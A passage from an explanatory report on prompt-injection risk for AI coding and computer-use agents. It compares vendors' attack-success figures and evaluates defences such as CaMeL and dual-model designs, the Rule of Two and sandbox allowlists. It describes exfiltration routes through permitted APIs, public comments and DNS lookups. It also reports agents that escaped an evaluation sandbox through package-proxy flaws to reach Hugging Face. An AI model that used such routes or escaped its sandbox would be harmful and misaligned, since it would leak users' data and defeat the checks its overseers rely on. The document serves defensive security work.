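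The true failure rate could be above zero even with no failures in 129 scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, a true failure rate of 2.3% per scenario would still produce no failures 5% of the time. The sample isn't random, because a future attacker can look for attacks that the scenarios left out.

The zero in the table is sometimes confused with an earlier zero for coding. VentureBeat reported from the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 that attacks in a constrained coding environment failed every time across 200 attempts, even without safeguards. The Opus 5 results include no zero for coding. Shade succeeded against Opus 5 in 13 of the 40 coding scenarios, and against Opus 4.8 in 38 of them when that model did not reason first. Either Anthropic's later models were easier to attack or the test was harder, and in both cases the earlier zero did not predict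 the later results well.

In the coding test, Anthropic let Shade optimise its attacks against earlier models and then ran them on the new ones, so even the Opus 5 result doesn't measure resistance to attacks optimised against that model. In the computer-use test, Shade optimised directly against the test cases.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every reported prompt injection test, although Anthropic also found it more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) describes the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, as close to Anthropic's best models at resisting adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, but weaker on a Gray Swan benchmark, mostly when it used a graphical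 interface.

OpenAI's results show how much the choice of attacker matters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect injections from the GPT-Red tests rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per attempt, so the failure rate fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. However, OpenAI had also trained the model against GPT-Red. On 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell only about threefold, from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra. Converting these figures to rates per attempt barely changes the comparison. The Gray Swan figures cover coding, tool use and computer use together.

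Astra's 8.5% is not directly comparable with the 2.0% that Anthropic reports for Opus 5 within 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic used attacks from the first quarter of 2026, and OpenAI also included attacks from April. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in Anthropic's test and 27.0% in OpenAI's.

### One attempt and many

An attacker seldom has to stop after one attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

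*P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

At *p* = 0.5%, the rate for Opus 4.5 in the public competition, this comes to about 39% for 100 attempts and 92% for 500.

Real attempts aren't independent, though, and developers' own figures let us check how much this matters. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for that model after 1, 10 and 100 attempts with very strong attacks. The other rows use VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.6 and those from the Opus 5 card, all without safeguards.

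| Test | Rate per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical screen | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% |

The formula overestimates every time because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, and using the average success rate gives too high a result whenever the rates differ. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half. The average is 5%, so the formula predicts that 100 attempts on each task will produce a success on 99% of tasks, but the attacker can't succeed on more than half.

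In the Opus 5 computer-use test, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario. The success rate in that scenario was about 7.5%, so an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in nine attempts. In each of the other 13 scenarios, all 200 attempts failed. A company can't tell from the 0.54% average whether its own agent does the kind of task that resists these attacks.

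Other kinds of dependence help the attacker. The formula assumes that he learns nothing from failure, but adaptive attackers improve with each attempt, as the searches by Nasr and colleagues did. If he practises on a rented copy of the model, the company sees only the attempt that worked. In the public competition, successful attacks on Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time when the organisers reran them. The first attempt the company receives then has at least a 50% chance of succeeding, rather than 0.5%.

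Practicing in private has limits too. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are targeting, and that somebody is more likely to notice repeated attempts. The attacker in the shopping-cart case can guess that the company uses a popular coding agent, but he may not know its standing instructions or the names of its internal tools.

Many agents also run on the same model, so they tend to fail together. This hardly changes the average risk for a single company, but the model's developer, or an insurer covering many companies, can expect long periods with few losses, interrupted by large ones.

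### Could falling rates make the problem negligible?

Developers have not promised a complete solution. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The public competition's report, whose co-authors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, calls for defences in the design of the whole system as well as in the model's training. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote that prevention is impossible in the general case but that blocking specific cases is getting much better. The proofs in the previous section don't quite establish that general prevention is impossible, but the newest figures support his claim about specific cases.

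Boris Cherny of Anthropic is more optimistic. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), he called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully". ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes a longer version, in which he adds that the injection success rate drops to "~0" when a well-trained model is combined with probes and auto mode.

The attack success rate in Anthropic's coding test fell more than twelvefold between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and Nakibly and Babo's census found few hidden injections on GitHub. If both numbers stay low, an ordinary project may lose more to stolen laptops and bad passwords than to issues containing injections. Casual attackers may also give up once the injections they copy stop working.

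The number of attempts an attacker makes depends on what they can gain. As companies give agents more valuable keys, each success becomes worth more, and automation reduces the effort each attempt takes. Training stops the easy attacks first, so a tenfold drop in the measured success rate may not make a determined attacker's work ten times harder. A low measured rate can also be misleading, because most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had attack success rates close to zero in earlier tests.

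Progress is also uneven between models. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 0.93% of attempts on Claude Sonnet 5 and 29.7% on Mythos 5. On the Gray Swan benchmark in the Opus 5 card, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% against the related model Luna. This matters even to a company that pays for the best model, because a harness may pass parts of a job to a cheaper one. Help Net Security mentions that Haiku 5.5 can serve as a coding assistant to Opus 5.5. If the cheaper model reads the stranger's issue and reports back, the attacker may only need to succeed against that model.

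Finally, a company would need to confirm that the risk had become negligible. If its agent faces 1,000 serious attempts a year, and the company wants no more than a 1% chance that any of them succeeds, then by the formula fewer than about one attempt in 100,000 can succeed. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would have to make roughly 300,000 independent attempts without success, and the result would hold only for attacks like the ones they tried. The coding test of Opus 5 had 8,000 attempts, about 45 of which succeeded. The public competition had about 272,000, spread over thirteen models.

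## Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

Testing can't easily show that the remaining risk is negligible, so some researchers no longer rely on the model to resist injected instructions. They split the agent to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses its actions, so an attacker can't persuade that model however he words his instructions.

### Two models and a controller

Most of these designs build on a proposal in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023). A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted content but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them and gives the privileged model variable names in place of untrusted text.

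Suppose the user asks for a summary of her latest email. The privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch the email, and the controller stores it as VAR1 and returns only that name. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as VAR2 and shows it to the user on the privileged model's command. An instruction hidden in the email can corrupt the summary, but it can't make the agent delete anything.

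Willison's one exception is that the quarantined model may return a choice from a fixed list of categories, because the controller can check that the answer is on the list. He called the solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. The design also treats everything the user types as trusted. If the developer in the shopping-cart case pastes the stranger's issue into her request, the privileged model processes it as if she had written it.

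Researchers at Google DeepMind found another weakness in 2025. Suppose the user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to look up the address and send the document. But the quarantined model extracts the address from the notes, and an attacker who has tampered with them can make it return his own address instead. The agent then follows the plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

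### How CaMeL works

The DeepMind team's answer was CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". It keeps the two models and adds a way to track where each piece of data came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, goes through a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

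1. The privileged model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It works from the user's request alone, and hasn't seen the email.
2. An interpreter, again ordinary software, runs the program. The first line fetches the email, and the interpreter labels it as untrusted.
3. The second line asks the quarantined model for Bob's address, in the format of an email address. The interpreter gives the answer the same label as the email it came from.
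4. The third line sends the reminder. Before making this call, the interpreter checks it against a policy, which allows sending only to trusted addresses. If the address is unknown, the interpreter can ask the user to approve it.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT* that the labels record both the sources of a value and who may read it. A policy is a small function that receives the proposed call, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call. It can therefore stop a confidential document from going to someone who isn't on the document's list of readers, even if the call was in the plan.

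CaMeL offers two kinds of protection. The first is control-flow integrity, which Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) define in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* as confining the agent's tool calls to a plan determined by trusted information. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the plan runs, but it can't add a new one. The second restricts which data can go into which call, and it is only as good as the policies written for it. CaMeL's designers acknowledge that prompt injection is not fully solved, partly because users have to write and maintain these policies and may tire of approving exceptions.

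*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* includes a computer-checked proof that one sample plan with such labels is secure however the quarantined model behaves. But an attacker who can see the arguments of calls that the policy refused can learn something about the private data behind them, though he learns nothing from the refused tool's name alone. An agent running on a public project would therefore have to keep the arguments of refused calls out of any public log.

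CaMeL checks its policies one tool call at a time, while the program is running. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before it starts. For example, if a security team requires approval before an agent cuts a computer off from the network, the check can reject a plan with no approval step and show the privileged model what is missing. The check approximates loops, so it sometimes rejects safe plans.

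### What the guarantee costs

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) compared CaMeL with an undefended agent on AgentDojo, using Gemini 2.5 Flash for both. The attack success rate is the share of attacked tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

| Agent | Tasks solved | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| CaMeL | 30.9% | 0.0% |

In a test by Hu and colleagues, who were promoting a rival design, CaMeL stopped every attack but solved only half as many tasks. To save computing time, they gave CaMeL's privileged model fewer retries than its default setting allows. This accounts for little of the gap, since they put the figure in the original CaMeL paper at about 35%. A stronger model might lose less, since Peters-Gill and colleagues tried an extension of CaMeL with five models and found that the loss tended to be smaller with more capable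 models.

The zero in the table is more convincing than the near-zero rates that Nasr and colleagues overturned with adaptive attacks. Hu and colleagues also used a fixed attack here, but rewording it would not give the quarantined model any tools. A missing or overly loose policy could still let an attacker misuse a planned call.

AgentDojo's tasks also suit this design. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that CaMeL's plans for these tasks averaged 4.9 calls to tools with clear functions, such as sending an email. The privileged model can usually work out such a plan in advance.

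### When the next step depends on the issue

The shopping-cart agent can't plan this way. Before the issue is read, the privileged model has no way to tell what is wrong or which file to open. It can plan to fetch the issue and run the refund tests, but its next command depends on the issue's text and the test results. Foerster and colleagues consider this a fundamental limit of the two-model pattern. If the untrusted data specifies the steps, the privileged model can't choose them without reading it.

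In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues took 232 debugging tasks based on real GitHub issues and added instructions to write a code to a new file or delete an existing one. An undefended agent using GPT-5.2 solved 61.2% of the tasks and followed the planted instructions in 97.0%. When they split the agent and let nothing pass from the quarantined side to the privileged side, it followed none of the planted instructions but also solved none of the tasks.

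The privileged model could try to get around this by writing a loop that gets a command from the quarantined model, runs it in the shell, returns the output, and repeats until the tests pass. This loop formally has control-flow integrity, because every call is a shell call that the plan provides for. But the argument of a shell call is itself a program, and here the quarantined model writes that program after reading the stranger's issue. The attacker doesn't need to change the plan, because the loop already runs whatever the quarantined model suggests.

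A fixed plan constrains an agent less when its tools are general-purpose. If the tool sends an email, the plan determines what the agent does and the data only fills in the details, but data passed to a shell can itself determine what the agent does. Limiting the quarantined model to writing a bug fix wouldn't help much, because running the tests would also run the code it wrote.

The interpreter can still limit where labelled data goes. If it labels the payments key so that only the payment service may receive it, an attempt to post the key in a GitHub comment fails, whatever text the issue contained. But keeping the label attached is difficult. The interpreter can track a value through its own program, but it can't track a shell command that reads the key from a configuration file, encodes it and saves it somewhere else.

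A cautious interpreter would have to give all shell output the labels of everything the shell could read. The bug fix would then carry the payments key's label, and the policy would block the pull request. The company could have a person approve each pull request, or keep the key off the agent's machine so that the label never spreads. A gateway can hold the key instead, and can also enforce rules on the requests it forwards.

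The guarantee that an attacker can't influence the agent's choice of actions, or their content, no longer holds, because he can affect which files the agent edits, which commands it runs and what it writes in the fix. A label can mark a fix as coming partly from an untrusted issue, but every legitimate fix for a stranger's bug report carries the same label. A policy that relies on this label and lets the agent propose legitimate fixes will also let through a fix with a back door.

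Some designs relax the separation. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets the model that reads untrusted data call tools, but restricts those calls once it has read something untrusted. In the shopping-cart case, such a model might still be able to search the code after opening the issue, but not to upload anything.

### Letting a little information through

Two designs from overlapping teams at the University of California, Berkeley, and elsewhere let the quarantined side send small amounts of information to the privileged side. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) allow only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance. For a bug-fixing agent, the quarantined model can report the type of bug, the file and the line number. The privileged model can then look for the fault without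 reading a sentence the attacker wrote. The team also limits how many values can pass at once, so nobody can encode a message in a long list of numbers.

Jacob and colleagues report that attack success fell to zero in their three case studies, which covered shopping, scheduling and bug fixing. But they count only attacks that replace the agent's task, not those that mislead it with false information. Their shopping agent reduces each product review to two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant it is. An attacker can't make this agent run his own commands, but he may still get his product a 10. He could also send the bug-fixing agent to the wrong file.

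Twin Agent, the design by Hu and colleagues, lets ordinary text pass between two models but keeps it short. One model reads the issue and monitors the other, which runs the commands without access to the issue. The first model sends the second hints of up to 100 characters about what to do next, and a detector checks each hint for injections. With GPT-5.2, this agent solved 62.5% of the 232 coding tasks, about the same as the undefended agent, but cost roughly twice as much to run. None of the fixed attacks succeeded.

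The team then attacked its own design by optimising malicious hints against the second model and adding text to the bug report that made the first model copy them. Malicious hints got past the detector in 57 of the 232 tasks, and the agent carried out the attack in 11 (4.7% of all tasks). None of these 11 attacks worked in five further runs, so their success seemed to depend partly on chance. Hu and colleagues say that Twin Agent has no formal guarantee.

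They also treated the repository and the output of commands as safe for the second model to read. In the shopping-cart case, both can contain text written by outsiders, and an injection there would bypass the 100-character limit and reach the model that runs the commands.

### Screens and teams of agents

An agent that uses a screen, mouse and keyboard also seems to need to see the result of each action before choosing the next. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to such agents by having the privileged model write one large plan with branches for whatever it expects could appear on the screen. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches. The quarantined model looks at the screen and answers questions such as whether a cookie notice is visible, and its answers determine which branch the agent follows.

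They tested it on OSWorld, a collection of ordinary computer tasks. Of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the defence, the protected agent solved 28% on the first attempt and 57% within five. Achieving the 57% rate in practice would require a way to recognise which of the five attempts worked. The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. A variant that calls the privileged model again at every step, while still hiding the data from it, used 29.6 times as many.

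Attackers could still choose which branch of the plan the agent followed. The researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's website. Their extra checks didn't reliably prevent this. Policies are also hard to write for such an agent, because a click at certain coordinates may log in, delete a file or do nothing, depending on what is on the screen. Shell commands present the same difficulty.

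Peters-Gill and colleagues found a further problem when several CaMeL agents work together. In their demonstration, one agent read a database of job applicants in which an attacker had planted an instruction. A coordinating agent had the data summarised and asked a third agent to send the summary to a colleague. Each agent followed its own plan correctly, but the third treated the whole message, including the attacker's instruction, as its user's request and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

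Their remedy sends trusted instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels. The benchmark's attacks rarely exploited the gap, but a harness that splits a coding job among several agents would need to close it.

### Meta's Rule of Two

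A company that can't separate untrusted text from the plan can instead remove one of the agent's other abilities. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent working without supervision have at most two of three properties in a session: processing untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but its third property also covers harm other than data theft.

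The shopping-cart agent has all three. To comply, the company would have to give up one of them:

| Property removed | Change to the agent | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | It reads only text and code from trusted authors | Direct use of strangers' bug reports, packages and web pages |
| Sensitive access | It works on public code without the company's keys | Refund tests against the payment service, and uploads by the agent |
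| Outside effects | It works offline and hands its fix to the developer | Refund tests, downloads and automatic pull requests |

Meta's example coding agent avoids untrusted input by filtering everything it reads by author. This suits a large company's internal code better than an open-source project. Meta also allows an agent's restrictions to change during a session. For instance, an agent could read the web first, then lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems. The shopping-cart agent would still need a connection to run its refund tests.

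The rule permits all three properties if a person or another reliable check approves the agent's actions. But as Willison described in 2023, people who see many requests learn to click "OK" without reading them. Meta also warns that a user may confirm a request blindly, and admits that the rule is a poor fit for agents that run in the background.

### What widely used harnesses do

The main coding tools have nevertheless relied on approval. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a survey from March 2026, reports that GitHub Copilot, Gemini Code Assist, Cursor and Codex ask the user before writing files or running commands. It also finds that existing methods of tracking labels slow agents down substantially.

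An August 2026 article in SC Media goes further and says that no mainstream harness has adopted CaMeL or the two-model pattern, naming Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI. The claim is unverified, and the writer works for Sophos, which sells security products. The survey is consistent with the claim but doesn't confirm it, because a harness could both ask for approval and separate its models.

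There are good reasons for slow adoption, even if the article overstates the case. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists problems to solve before companies could rely on CaMeL in production. For example, CaMeL trusts the user's first prompt, and it can leak data indirectly through side channels such as timing. The larger obstacle is that developers sell these harnesses as tools for almost any task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, quoted in Conffab's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on current language models. They recommend building agents for narrower jobs and deliberately limiting what each can do.

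## What the sandbox contains and how data still leaves

Wiesen recalls in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that when he joined the Codex engineering team in September 2025, Codex users on Windows had to either approve nearly every command, even those that only read files, or let the agent run everything unchecked. A sandbox lets commands run without approval as long as they stay within fixed limits. These limits are the same whatever text led the model to issue the command.

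### Files, processes and network

A sandbox's file rules set which folders a command can read or change, and its network rules set which outside computers the command can contact. Both must also apply to every process (running program) that the command starts. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by NVIDIA's AI Red Team, explains that a harness can inspect a command before running it but can't monitor or control the programs that the command then launches, so an attacker can reach a forbidden program through a permitted one. Rules in the operating system cover both programs. The team considers lists of forbidden commands largely redundant once those rules are in place.

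Sandboxes differ in how far they separate the agent from the rest of the machine. Codex runs commands on the developer's own computer and restricts them with features of the operating system. These are Seatbelt on macOS and, on Linux, Landlock for files and seccomp for the network, according to an analysis that Willison (2025) published. A container gives commands their own set of files but usually shares the host computer's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a flaw in the kernel could let a command escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel.

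According to ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox*, Vercel runs the agent's code in a container inside a small virtual machine and relies on the virtual machine as the security boundary. The firewall runs on the host, so code that had taken over the virtual machine still couldn't switch it off. Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, describes another arrangement, in which the Claude Code, Codex or Pi harness sends every command to a separate Linux sandbox. Commands there can access only the folders and outside computers that the user has allowed.

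None of these sandboxes checks whether a permitted action serves the user. Fixing the refund bug and adding a back door to the refund code are both edits to the project folder, so a sandbox that allows the fix also allows the back door. OpenAI relies on the model's training to prevent such misuse. NVIDIA's guidance does not cover the risk of manipulated output and makes the user responsible for catching it.

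### What Codex allows by default

OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, published in November 2026, uses a built-in profile called "workspace" to explain the company's choice of defaults. Under this profile, commands can write in the project folder and read most files that the user can read, but they can't connect to the network. The shopping-cart agent could edit the refund code without asking, but it couldn't change Codex's settings or the project's Git hooks, which are scripts that the version-control program Git runs automatically when a developer saves or shares work.

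OpenAI allows broad read access because many ordinary tasks use compilers and build tools that need libraries and settings from outside the project. It admits that this can expose configuration files containing API keys. A hijacked shopping-cart agent could read the payments key in the project folder and probably the GitHub token in the saved login file too. Only the block on network access would stop it from uploading them.

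Users can tighten the file rules. OpenAI's *Permissions*, which documents these profiles, includes a sample that makes the project folder writable but blocks all access to files whose names end in ".env", where developers often keep keys. This would protect the payments key if its file had such a name, but it would also stop the refund tests from reading the key, because the tests run under the same rules as any other command. On Linux and Windows, Codex may need a limit on how many folders deep it searches for matching files before the sandbox starts, and a file below that depth could stay readable.

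An agent can do harm even without network access. In an example from OpenAI, an agent alters a code-formatting tool installed in the project folder. If the developer's editor later runs that tool, the altered code runs outside the sandbox with the editor's network access, so a key could leave the machine after the agent has finished.

### NVIDIA's nine controls

NVIDIA's team divides its advice into controls that it considers mandatory against the most serious attacks and others that it recommends.

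| Control | Status | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Block network access except to known-good destinations | Mandatory | Prevent data theft and remote control of the machine |
| Block writes outside the workspace | Mandatory | Keep the agent from planting files that other programs run automatically |
| Block writes to configuration files everywhere | Mandatory | Protect hooks, skills and connectors, which often run outside the sandbox |
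| Block reads outside the workspace | Recommended | Hide keys and details of the machine |
| Sandbox the whole code editor and everything it starts | Recommended | Cover hooks, skills and start-up scripts as well as commands |
| Give the sandbox its own kernel | Recommended | Limit the damage from a kernel flaw |
| Ask for approval every time an action would break the isolation | Recommended | Keep one approval from covering later actions |
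| Inject secrets instead of sharing them with the agent | Recommended | Keep keys out of places such as environment variables |
| Manage how long each sandbox lasts | Recommended | Prevent a build-up of code and keys |

Codex's workspace profile comes close to NVIDIA's three mandatory controls but lacks the first recommended one, which restricts what the agent can read outside the workspace. NVIDIA ranks read restrictions below network restrictions, which makes sense as long as the network restrictions work. If they fail, everything the agent can read is exposed. Even if the sandbox confined reading to the workspace, the agent could still read the payments key, because the company keeps it in the project folder.

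NVIDIA and OpenAI disagree about whether one approval should cover later actions. In a May 2026 account of how it runs Codex internally, OpenAI (2026) says that users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. NVIDIA calls a single approval that covers many later actions inadequate. If the developer approves uploads to an unfamiliar server for the session before the agent opens the stranger's issue, the approval still applies afterwards, when the agent may be following the attacker's instructions. But asking every time makes users more likely to approve carelessly.

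NVIDIA limits the number of approval requests. It blocks access to the most sensitive files, even if a user would approve it, and lets the agent work freely on ordinary files in the workspace. It also permits a few specific exceptions. Everything else needs a person's approval. OpenAI reduces the number of requests with an automatic reviewer, a second agent that sees the planned action and recent context and can approve low-risk actions itself. That context may include the stranger's issue, in which case the reviewer is also reading untrusted content.

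### Why agents get a connection anyway

Full isolation would close the direct routes out of the sandbox, and OpenAI's initial design for the cloud version of Codex came close to it. At the May 2025 release, OpenAI (2025) described a container that lost internet access before the agent began work, so the user had to load the code, tools and packages in advance. This is enough for a fix that needs nothing new, but an agent that discovers a missing package halfway through cannot get it.

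Developers mostly want agents for jobs that need more connections than that. Cloudflare, which sells sandboxes, writes in *Agents have their own computers with Sandboxes GA* that an agent working as a developer will often need a full computer, because it has to copy projects from elsewhere, build code in many languages and run servers. The shopping-cart agent needs to reach at least GitHub, a package registry and the payment service.

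The usual compromise is an allowlist, a list of the network destinations that the sandbox may reach. OpenAI's internal policy for Codex permits expected destinations, blocks certain others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Within OpenAI, Codex's web searches return pages only from a cache that the company keeps. Other users have to set up such limits themselves. According to the Codex documentation, a profile that turns on network access gets the full network by default, and OpenAI advises adding rules for particular domains.

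An allowlist for a coding agent soon includes services that accept data as well as supply it. *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem*, by the security vendor Formal, examines a template for running Claude Code in a container. The template's firewall permits connections to GitHub, the npm registry of JavaScript packages, Anthropic's API, an error-logging service, a service for switching features on and off, and two sites for the code editor. Formal points out that keys could leave in a package published on npm or a note posted on GitHub. The firewall checks only network addresses, so it can't distinguish downloading a package from publishing one at the same address.

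### Permitted services as exits

An attacker can usually become a customer of a service that the sandbox permits. In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, its agent for everyday office work, the security company PromptArmor showed how an attacker could exploit this. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that blocks network access to most destinations. Its allowlist, which is meant to help stop injected instructions from sending out the user's files (Willison, 2026), included Anthropic's own API.

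PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a demonstration in which a user gave Cowork a folder of confidential property documents and a file of instructions found online. Hidden text in the instructions led the agent to upload a loan estimate to Anthropic's API using credentials for the attacker's account. The attacker could then open the document, which contained financial details and parts of Social Security numbers. Cowork never asked for approval. The network rule allowed the upload because Anthropic's API was a permitted destination, and the rule did not restrict which account received the file.

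PromptArmor ran this demonstration on Claude Haiku, a smaller model. In a different scenario, it also got Opus 4.5, the hardest model to attack in Gray Swan's public competition, to send out customer records by the same route. These single demonstrations don't measure how often the attack would work, but they show that data could leave by this route whenever an injection succeeded. PromptArmor says that the researcher Johann Rehberger had earlier reported the weakness in Claude's chat product, and that Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it. *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reports that by 16 January Anthropic was updating Cowork's virtual machine to restrict file access.

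Removing Anthropic's API from the list would be safe only if nothing in the virtual machine needed it. Otherwise the rule has to restrict the account as well as the address, so a program must read each request and check whose credentials it carries. Formal argues for this kind of inspection. A gateway that supplies the key itself is well suited to it.

Network rules can also miss traffic that never passes through the sandbox. Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* warns that Cowork's rules don't apply to its web search and page-fetching tools. Cowork's browser also runs outside the virtual machine, in the user's own Chrome, with the user's logins. A company that checks only the allowlist could easily overlook both routes.

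A permitted service can also relay traffic to destinations that aren't on the list. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) draws this lesson from a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped from an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Their sandbox had no internet access, but it could reach a package proxy, a server that downloads software packages for other machines. Within about an hour, the agents found two previously unknown flaws in the proxy and used its connection to get out.

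GitLab concludes that if an agent can take over a service on its sandbox's allowlist, it can reach everything that service can reach. GitLab thinks the agents were stuck on a task and looking for a shortcut, so this wasn't a prompt injection. But a hijacked agent with the same skills could get out in a similar way, without the attacker having to find the flaws.

GitLab recommends blocking the administrative functions of a package proxy that downloads never use and letting the proxy contact only the registries it serves. It also recommends watching for unusual traffic, such as large outbound transfers, and securing every internal service that untrusted code can reach as if the service were on the open internet. Codex's default block on local and private network addresses helps keep untrusted code from reaching such services. None of these measures would have stopped the Cowork attack, in which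 Anthropic's API worked as designed.

Publication is harder to control because the attacker doesn't need an account on the service or a flaw in it. Suppose the shopping-cart agent is supposed to comment on the stranger's issue when the fix is ready. A comment containing the payments key would go to the same address, from the same company account and with the same GitHub token, as one announcing the fix, and anyone could read it. Checking the account would not help, and a filter that searches comments for the key could miss it if the agent had encoded it first.

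The company could have a person read each comment before it appears, or let the agent write only to a private project. Blocking GitHub altogether would make the agent useless for this job. GitLab, a rival code-hosting service, has an agent sandbox that always allows connections to the customer's GitLab site, so the customer can't block it. Attackers have used public comments to steal keys that were kept inside the sandbox.

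### When the enforcement fails

Even a carefully chosen allowlist depends on the software that enforces it. Claude Code's sandbox sends all outgoing traffic through a local program that is supposed to block every destination not on the list. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports two failures. In one, the sandbox allowed all outgoing traffic when a user set it to block everything. Anthropic fixed this on 26 November 2025, five weeks after the sandbox's general release.

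The other flaw could let traffic reach unapproved destinations even when the user had set an allowlist. It was present for more than five months, from the general release in October until the following spring. The researcher Aonan Guan says version 2.1.90 fixed it in April 2026. Anthropic says its team had already found the flaw and shipped the fix in version 2.1.88 on 31 March, three days before Guan reported it.

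Guan also complains that Anthropic didn't tell users. The release notes left out the second flaw, and the public security notice for the first flaw named an underlying software library that few Claude Code users would recognise. A team that had chosen to block all network access could have had an open network for five weeks and never found out.

Vercel's firewall is supposed to stop data from reaching servers outside the allowlist. In *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, Smalley (2026) reports that the security start-up AIR got data to an unapproved server through an approved one. The sandbox never contacted the unapproved server directly, so its traffic looked normal. Vercel had no patch when Smalley wrote in October 2026, and AIR said Vercel didn't yet know how it would make one. AIR had found no sign that anyone had used the flaw in an attack, but couldn't rule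 it out.

Two months earlier, Vercel had put up $1 million for a two-week challenge to break out of the sandbox or defeat its firewall. AIR believes the flaw had existed for a long time. If so, it went undetected during the challenge, when many skilled people had a good reason to look for it.

A setting can also provide less isolation than its name suggests. Amazon's AgentCore Code Interpreter, a service in which agents run code, has a sandbox mode with "no network access". Researchers at BeyondTrust found that this mode still allowed DNS queries, the lookups that translate a website's name into a numerical address, which could carry data out. The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026) reports that Amazon considers this intended behaviour. Amazon tells customers who need complete isolation to use a different mode, which runs the service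 in a private network they control, and recommends filtering the lookups. NVIDIA likewise advises limiting lookups to trusted servers.

By default, GitLab's automated agent jobs (called "flows") run without a sandbox if it fails to start. The log shows a warning, but the network rules no longer apply, and the job may finish normally. From version 19.6, an administrator can choose a setting that makes such jobs fail instead. The setting works by checking that the sandbox program is present, so GitLab can't guarantee isolation for projects that supply their own machine image or set-up script.

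The set-up script needs particular care because it runs before the sandbox starts. GitLab warns in the Japanese edition of its guide that the script can read every variable in the job's environment, including the access token of the user who started the flow. The script is loaded only from the project's main branch, so a stranger can't change it just by proposing an edit. GitLab recommends that a security reviewer approve every change. The guide also shows administrators how to run a test flow that reports what the sandbox blocks, which would reveal that the sandbox was missing even if nobody had noticed in the log.

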